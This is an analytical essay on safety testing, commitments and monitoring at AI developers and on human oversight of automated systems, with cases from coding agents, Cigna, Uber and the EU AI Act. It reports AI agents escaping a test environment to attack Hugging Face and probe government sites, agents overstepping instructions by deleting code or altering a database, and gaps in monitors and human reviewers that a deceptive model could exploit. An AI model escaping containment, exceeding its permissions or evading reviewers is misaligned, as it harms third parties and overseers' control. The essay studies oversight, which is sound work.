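Google said that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Labeling a model experimental does little to reduce the risk if the public can already use it, though the label might justify less paperwork for a trial with a few hundred users. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, although it had not published the evaluations at launch.

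Because the documents were late, outsiders had to take the tests on trust for three to six weeks, though the delay does not prove that either company skipped them. Writing up results is the easiest step to postpone when a launch is close, because customers can use the model without reading its model card. Once the model is out, a company can no longer respond to a bad result by delaying the release and would have to withdraw or restrict the product instead.

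### Commitments that companies rewrote

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor.

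Such a clause can reasonably be defended on the grounds that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding it from OpenAI's customers may prevent little harm. But the promise to stay more protective than the rival sets only a relative minimum. If OpenAI requires ten safeguards and a rival releases a comparable model with four, OpenAI could drop to five and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to two, OpenAI could go to three. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Two companies that each treat the other's model as the baseline could both find that their own reductions add little risk.

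Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic removed this unconditional commitment from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports and public safety goals instead, and would still consider delaying development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

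The company gave several reasons:

- If it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.
- The science of evaluation had turned out to be too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Some of the strongest safeguards were probably beyond what any one company could achieve without help from governments.

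Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were moving so fast. He was explaining his own company's decision on the record, so there is little doubt that competition influenced it. The published reasons can't establish whether Anthropic also wanted to protect its revenue, because a company that sincerely believed its presence at the frontier made the world safer would have made the same change as one that wanted to keep its customers.

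The first reason is partly persuasive, because a pause by one company would not stop the others, and Anthropic would lose influence over them. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping requires a sacrifice, and a company that withdraws the promise for that reason has kept it only while it required none. The second reason is harder to answer, because a rule tied to a threshold that nobody can measure will lead to arguments about measurement when a decision is most urgent.

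Auditors who check only for violations will miss a decline in testing if the company has changed its rules to allow it. Suppose a policy requires six weeks of testing. The company tests its first model for six weeks and its second for four, which is a violation. It then lowers the requirement to four weeks. It tests the third model for four weeks, which complies with the new policy but is a third less testing than the first model received. If the company had changed the policy before testing the second model, there would have been no violation. Only an auditor who compared every model with the first policy would notice the decline.

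The change may still be justified, for example if two of the six weeks were spent on tests that never found anything. To find out, the auditor would have to ask what problems the deleted tests used to find and whether anything else now finds those problems.

A company can also leave its safety rules unchanged and dispute what they require. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model's cyber capability as High, and the framework seemed to require protection against misaligned behaviour at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the accusation. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement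 to apply only to models that could also act independently for long periods.

That may be what the framework's drafters intended. The danger is that a company under pressure settles each ambiguity just when the stricter interpretation would delay a product. The Deepwater Horizon crew did something similar with the two pressure readings, though they had to explain away a physical measurement rather than interpret a sentence, as OpenAI did. A company could reduce this problem by publishing its interpretation before it knows which model the rule will affect.

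### California's lawsuit and the gaps in monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since disclosed other incidents in which its agents got past safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, fines of $2,500 per violation, and the surrender of profits.

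California Attorney General Bonta's central allegation, in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is that the attack was the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state makes these claims "based on information and belief", which means that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

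He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the paragraph making this charge does not identify them. If the state can produce a written procedure and show that staff or managers ignored it, the court will have evidence of an ordinary violation, which is rare in the public record on AI developers. The appropriate remedy would then depend on whether, for example, a researcher skipped a security step to finish an experiment or an executive ordered the experiment to continue.

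Bonta also objects in the complaint that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and testing its models. But testers often have a good reason to do this, because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. Containment and monitoring during the test then have to protect the public instead. Removing the refusals bypasses a safety control only if those protections are missing or inadequate.

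Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment. The complaint leaves both possibilities open. An employee who saw an alert and carried on to meet a deadline would have committed a violation, but not if the employee never saw the alert because no monitor covered that area. Whether production pressure played a part depends heavily on which of these happened.

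OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Pusateri also said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

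OpenAI and the California Attorney General also disagree about how open the company has been. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI did tell it about more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of agents during testing. This figure comes from OpenAI but was reported by its opponent in court, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each case was. Companies also differ in what they would count, and a developer that looked less carefully would report fewer cases.

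OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. In August, the company explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. This admission goes against the company's interest, so it deserves more weight than a general assurance that safety comes first.

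It does not show that anyone broke a promise. If OpenAI had told the public that it constantly watched all such tests, as California alleges, managers had promised a control that did not fully exist. If OpenAI had promised to monitor only the riskiest work, it misjudged which work that was. More time or money might have prevented that mistake, but OpenAI has not said that it limited monitoring to save either.

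Monitoring currently takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, so monitoring a cluster of 1,000 processors running models with tools takes the equivalent of about 200 more. Researchers who are short of computing power could use those 200 for experiments. Staff therefore have a constant reason to argue that their own project is safe enough to exempt. They will often be right, which makes the argument harder to refuse.

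Under OpenAI's new procedure, the system pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from the night before NASA's *Challenger* launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. But staff still have to carry out the pause, which may mean interrupting an expensive run for what looks like yet another false alarm. OpenAI has not said how often staff have followed the rule.

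In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune, citing anonymous sources, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, who had led the team, wrote publicly that it had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. This is only indirect evidence, because the team did research and did not operate a safety control, but managers apparently announced a measure and then did not give it the resources they had promised.

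### Pauses in training

Developers have also stopped work at times. OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical level, according to Fortune (2026). When Astra appeared to reach that level in August, OpenAI slowed development. For two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had involved great cost and delays to research.

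The pause is the best evidence so far that a written threshold can make an AI developer give up time and money. It was partial, since some training and evaluation of Astra continued in environments that met the new standards, but the framework's purpose was to get safeguards in place, not to stop all work.

It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. The Hugging Face incident had become public on 21 July, little more than two weeks before OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident, though it had underlined their urgency. Because its agents had just attacked another business, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to slow down even without a written rule. The events were so close together that outsiders can't separate the incident's effect from the framework's.

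Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical levels its drafters had imagined. OpenAI describes the changes as a broader tightening of its standards. The company has a good reason to revise the framework, which covers risks during research less thoroughly than the July incident suggests it should. But OpenAI is also rewriting a rule just after that rule became burdensome. If the new version still requires the company to stop when a model reaches the Critical level, the revision will look like a repair. If it lets development continue while staff work on the safeguards, a future model like Astra could go ahead in full compliance.

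OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed it was reviewing incidents involving federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Both pauses came before California sued, so the lawsuit can't have prompted them, though Bonta had subpoenaed the company in September.

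Anthropic's conduct makes its revised policy harder to judge. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, linked the pause to two incidents the company had reported in late July. The two statements may refer to different models, so they don't necessarily conflict.

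Anthropic stopped some training a few months after it had dropped its firm commitment to do so. This counts against the view that the revision meant it would never pause. It doesn't show that the old commitment was unnecessary, because that commitment was for open-ended pauses that begin with a test result while competitors carry on. Such a pause would set a developer back much more than one of a few weeks after an embarrassing incident.

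Commercial pressure can also encourage caution as well as haste. Axios noted that both companies were preparing for expected public share offerings. A delayed model might disappoint investors, but so might a lawsuit or another attack on someone else's computers. A pause soon after a scandal may therefore make commercial sense, and it is weak evidence of what the same managers would do if only their own testers knew of a problem.

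### What AI engineers told interviewers

Press reports and lawsuits concentrate on a few dramatic episodes, while the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, found that engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that nobody could explain. Many could also describe safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to.

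They blamed commercial and deadline pressure, box-ticking compliance processes, and rewards for speed over rigour. Vlasceanu said that raising concerns hurt people professionally. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and use "compliance theatre" for organisations that display a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it.

If these engineers describe their position accurately, they resemble the Australian nurses, who knew what the check was for but felt they had no time to do it, more than the operators in theories of drift, who stop seeing the risk. More training would then achieve little, as Vlasceanu argues. Changing who can delay a release and what earns a promotion would be more useful.

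The study's obvious weakness is that it relies on interviews, and people seldom describe themselves as the problem. An engineer who lost interest in testing may remember a manager who wouldn't allow it, and the researchers did not watch anyone work, so they could not check such accounts. People who agree to a long interview about ethics probably also care more about it than their colleagues do. Caroline Jay, who supervised the research, said that it was "not a story about bad companies or bad engineers". That is fair to the interviewees, but it is also what one would expect to hear when only engineers are interviewed. Their managers might have described costly safeguards that did little.

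The study also covers a much wider group than staff at the companies that train the most capable models, and the problems the engineers mentioned are mostly everyday ones. An engineer who can't get time to check a loan-scoring system for bias is in a different position from a specialist testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The specialist can cite a published framework and has colleagues who work only on safety, but the specialist's company may also lose far more money from a delay. The Manchester researchers plan a larger survey, which could show how common these complaints are and whether they differ by type of employer.

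### How often the procedures held

Companies publish their revised policies but not how long testers spent on a model, so news that testing was cut short has to come from staff who risk their jobs by talking.

| Case | Best evidence that it happened | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| About a week of tests for GPT-4o | Anonymous staff, with partial agreement from an unnamed company representative | Whether the tests were worse for it |
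| Days of tests for later OpenAI models | Anonymous testers, while OpenAI agreed that tests had become shorter | Whether automation made up for the lost time |
| GPT-4 trial in India | A named former employee, then Microsoft's admission | Whether a deadline was the reason |
| Late documents from Google and xAI | Public release dates | How thorough the tests were before release |
| Changed commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own policies | Whether the new rules protect people less |
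| Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's own statement | What it had promised, and what managers knew |
| Breach of OpenAI's internal policies | California's allegation | Whether it happened |

Counting these cases would not show which company is safest. OpenAI appears most often, but it is one of the largest developers, has had many staff leave and talk to reporters, and has published much about its own failures since July 2026. A more secretive company could have worse procedures yet have a shorter entry in the table.

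Above all, the record can't show how often staff followed procedures. Suppose that developers made 40 major releases and reporters learned of four rushed tests. If staff leak half of such cases, there were about eight, or one release in five. If they leak one in ten, there were about 40, or every release. Nobody knows the leak rate, and it probably changes with the mood inside each company.

Cases in which safety procedures hold up under pressure are also hard to count. A company that delays a launch because testers found a problem may tell no one if it had never announced a date. The public apparently learned of Anthropic's pause only when it was over or well under way. Companies may also announce pauses that make them look responsible and not disclose those that reveal a serious fault.

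To estimate how often pressure compromises safety testing, researchers would need to know, for every release, including those that went smoothly, how much time the company originally planned for each test, how much time testers got, and whether any result changed the launch date. Developers already have most of this information in their calendars and project records. If a company's tests never delay a launch, its models might be very safe, or it might not accept a failing result. Researchers couldn't tell which from the launch dates alone.

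## Human oversight of AI in everyday use

People who check an AI system's output usually have other work to finish. When they have many cases to check and are rewarded for speed, the check can easily become a formality. The best measurements of this come from programmers who approve the actions of coding agents. The cases of an American health insurer and a fatal test-car crash show how employers can make careful checking unlikely.

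### Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI that writes and runs software. Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can read files and edit those in an agreed folder. By default, it needs the user's approval for anything else.

The approval prompts exist because agents sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions one agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another that tried to alter a live database. It also reports that users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026. The two figures may cover different users, so the increase doesn't show that people became less careful.

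Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported similar behaviour among OpenAI's own staff in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A sizable minority had written rules that approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. These users broke no rule, because the software offers the setting, but they disabled the control much as a machine operator does by bridging the switch on a guard.

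### What a high approval rate shows

An approval rate of 97% could reflect careful review if nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five of them are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The first reviewer prevents all the harm and the second prevents none, but their approval rates differ by only half a percentage point.

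Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer examines every request that would take Codex outside its sandbox and approves about 99% of them. Boredom can't explain an automated system's high approval rate, so presumably most of the requests are routine.

Anthropic argues that users approve permission requests reflexively, based partly on the finding that they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This comparison is at most suggestive, because a user may reject a plan that is clumsy or solves the wrong problem but has little reason to reject a request to run a routine test.

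Planting dangerous requests is a much better test, because the researchers know what the reviewer should have refused. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

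The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repeated prompts may have worn them down. But people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless testers could be overrepresented in the later results.

The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative. Testers weren't randomly assigned deadlines, so the study can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of boredom. Still, the testers missed about six out of seven clearly dangerous commands, so it would be surprising if ordinary users were reliable.

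### The time needed for 200 prompts

Anthropic says that developers are asked to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day through prompts. A programmer who gets 200 prompts a day would need 1 hour and 40 minutes to spend 30 seconds on each, or under seven minutes at two seconds each.

| Time per prompt | 200 prompts a day | 32 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 minutes |
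| 2 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute |

Reading each request properly therefore takes the programmer an extra 93 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the programmer meets one every five days and spends nearly eight extra hours reading for each one. That time is well spent if the command would have wiped a company's database, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file. The employer sees the lost day of work every week, but would see the benefit only by knowing what would have happened without the check.

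Even thirty seconds may not be enough to understand a command. A short command can run a long program, which the user would have to read to know what the command does. Trębacz and colleagues mention lack of expertise and fatigue among the reasons users approve commands without understanding them.

The right-hand column shows why it helps to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, which would reduce 200 prompts to 32. A programmer could read those in about 15 minutes. The remaining prompts would also be more likely to matter, because most harmless actions would run inside the sandbox without one.

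### Automated reviewers

Three vendors have gone further and replaced most human approvals with a second AI model. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode. Anthropic made its equivalent, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August. The makers of the coding tool Cursor also turned on an automated reviewer by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading prompts carefully once they have seen enough of them. Their reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

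The vendors have changed a rule that users weren't following. The change is probably an improvement for the typical user, since the automated check caught over six times as many of the planted commands as people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users selected their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

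Anthropic conceded that replacing careful manual approval with its automated check was "arguably a regression". When it tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues add that an AI model deliberately hiding its intentions might write a request that looks harmless to the reviewer.

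The vendors also gain from fewer interruptions. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. That is a good commercial reason to publish evidence that human approval works badly, so outside researchers should repeat the experiment with programmers working on their own code.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the patient's file first. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the file. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

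Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checks whether Cigna accepts the billed treatment for the patient's diagnosis, and sends mismatches to a doctor for sign-off. It works more like a table lookup than a modern AI model, and Cigna denies that it is AI. The case is still relevant to human oversight of AI because the doctor's job was to check a computer's output.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. The doctors probably denied claims in batches rather than glancing at each one for about a second. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor says, "We literally click and submit," and explains that it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at once. No one can read 50 claims in ten seconds, so the signature showed only that a doctor had clicked to submit the denials.

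ProPublica reported that one doctor could deny as many as 60,000 claims a month. Spending five minutes on each would take 5,000 hours, roughly what 30 doctors work in a month. Cigna would have had to pay those doctors, and probably also some of the claims they examined. The published documents don't show that Cigna set its doctors a speed target, but the volume made one almost unnecessary because it left no time to examine each claim.

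Cigna said in court that ProPublica's article was "misleading and inflammatory" and that the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the defence that PxDx is a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments.

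If a rule gives the same answer for every claim with the same two codes, a doctor who studies each one may add little, and patients benefit when an insurer pays simple claims quickly. The risk to patients comes from fast denials, which can leave them with unexpected bills. A patient's file may also contain a reason to make an exception, which is why a doctor was supposed to look at it. If Cigna thought the review was useless for these claims, it could have asked regulators and customers to accept denials without one.

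It isn't known how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, suggested that PxDx might be making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. She cited a different type of denial, for treatments that need advance approval, about 80% of which were overturned. The comparison is weak because the two processes deal with different claims.

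Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and others brought a similar case in Connecticut. In late March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed some of the California claims to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the system. Drozd replied that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

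The judge was deciding whether the patients had a plausible case, not whether they had proved it. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again, and he removed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims had not gone through PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, shows that two named plaintiffs remained and that both sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent other patients, and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

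### The Uber test car in Arizona

Cigna's doctors at least had to act before a claim was denied. Someone who monitors an automated system has nothing to do until it fails, and may not notice when it does. Programmers who use AI agents are moving towards this kind of monitoring. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer of the agent's steps individually and interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. This could be a sensible use of their attention if they keep watching.

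On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for nearly a third of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time to avoid the collision.

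The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

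The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to allow for a false alarm and give the operator time to take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not to make it less severe. The design therefore relied on the operator when she had almost no time left.

Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations of 20 possible movements by the pedestrian, the car with Volvo's system on avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The two companies told the NTSB that the systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Uber solved these technical problems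 in the nine months between the crash and its return to public roads, by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on the brakes, so it could evidently have solved them before the crash.

### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, who used a simpler tablet. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test vehicles on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the operator more to do and removed a layer of protection, since a second person might have seen the pedestrian or reminded the operator to watch the road.

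Uber also tried to keep operators attentive by filming them with a camera in each car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Over about ten months, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. They fired nine and retrained the rest. Because they reviewed so little footage, they probably missed many more. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos. She had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for good overall performance a few months earlier.

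The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and as in the theories of drift, a clean record made the check seem unnecessary. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that complacency gets worse as the automation improves.

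Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency also contributed to the crash. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager who worked only on safety. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

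### Press reports of deadline pressure at Uber

The claim that Uber faced a deadline comes from journalists, who relied mainly on unnamed employees and internal documents, and does not appear in the NTSB's findings. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, cited a New York Times report that Uber planned to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December. Managers had switched to a single operator per car despite some employees' safety concerns.

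Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* summarised further details from the same newspaper. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving programme, and staff were anxious to impress him with a test ride planned for April. The cars were struggling to drive even 13 miles between operator interventions. Employees warned managers that an operator working alone was less likely to stay alert over long periods. An Uber spokesperson replied that the second employee had been there to collect feedback on the car, not to ensure safety.

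Even if that reply accurately describes the job on paper, a passenger assigned to watch the car's behaviour also sees the road, and a driver with a colleague in the next seat is less likely to watch television. Uber removed this protection without replacing it, perhaps because nobody had listed it as a safety control.

The most serious press claim is that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to give Khosrowshahi a good ride. Matousek and Bort reported this from employees and documents in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. Sudden braking at false alarms would have spoiled the ride. The NTSB recorded only technical reasons for turning it off. Both accounts could be true, since engineers with a real technical problem and an important upcoming demonstration would have had two reasons to choose the quick solution.

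Uber said that the change to one operator let it run more test cars, which is reasonable evidence of production pressure even without the press reports. The evidence that a particular launch date or test ride caused the crash is much weaker.

### A target for agreeing with the software

An employer can also discourage staff from disagreeing with a computer by measuring how often they do. In 2023, STAT News reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep actual stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who deviated risked discipline.

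A target like this largely defeats the purpose of having a person involved, because the person is useful only when the prediction is wrong. UnitedHealth said the tool helped guide care and did not decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to proceed, but the allegations have not been proved.

Two American judges provided better-documented examples of a missing check later that year. Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey each withdrew an error-filled court order. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, they explained that a clerk or an intern had used an AI tool to help draft it. Both orders had gone out without the usual review in the judge's office. Neither judge blamed workload, so these are not examples of pressure, but the cases show that an office can have a sound procedure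 for checking AI output and still publish a draft that skipped it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

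- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

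These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

The Act would probably not have covered the three main cases above even if they had happened in Europe. Most programming is not on its list of high-risk uses. Software that only applies rules written by people, as PxDx apparently does, generally falls outside its definition of AI. Cars have their own safety legislation, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

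Article 14 also doesn't mention workload. It sets no minimum time for a review, no maximum number of cases per person, and no limit on targets that reward speed or agreement with the software. An employer could train a reviewer, warn them about over-relying on the software, provide an override button, and still assign 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 14.4 seconds for each.

A regulator could still argue that such oversight is not "effective", or that "necessary support" includes enough staff. This seems reasonable, because an override button doesn't protect anyone if the reviewer has no time to work out when to use it. But the text lets the employer, who pays for the reviewer's time, decide how much is enough.

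## Which findings carry over to AI, and what they imply for its governance

Research on older industries supports a fairly confident prediction that staff at AI companies will skip or shorten checks that slow them down, but gives much less support to the prediction that a disaster will follow. In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies are predisposed to drift towards failure. They identified four mechanisms in the *Challenger* accident, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, and think that AI companies now show all four.

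### Testing the four mechanisms

- Production pressure: safety work comes to look like an obstacle, until the people urging caution have to prove their case.
- False assurance from prior success: people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy: specialisation and layers of management keep safety information from the people who could act on it.
- Erosion of independent oversight: a regulator gets used to cooperating with a company and stops checking for itself.

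There is good evidence that AI developers face production pressure. Staff described a rushed week of tests for GPT-4o, and Anthropic's chief science officer cited competition when the company withdrew its commitment to pause.

The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the incidents of July 2026, which people reassured by a near miss would not normally do. The caution may be temporary, since Cook and Rasmussen expected organisations to pull back after a near miss and later work closer to the limit than before.

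Three Mile Island is the main example of structural secrecy. Operators there had got used to handling minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. When a relief valve stuck open, the control room readings partly contradicted one another, and the operators had not been trained for that combination of faults. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that products came first. That is doubtful evidence of secrecy. One of them, Jan Leike, was an OpenAI executive who complained about the company's priorities, not about information failing to reach the top. OpenAI's monitoring gaps are a better example, because the company learned of the July attack from its victim.

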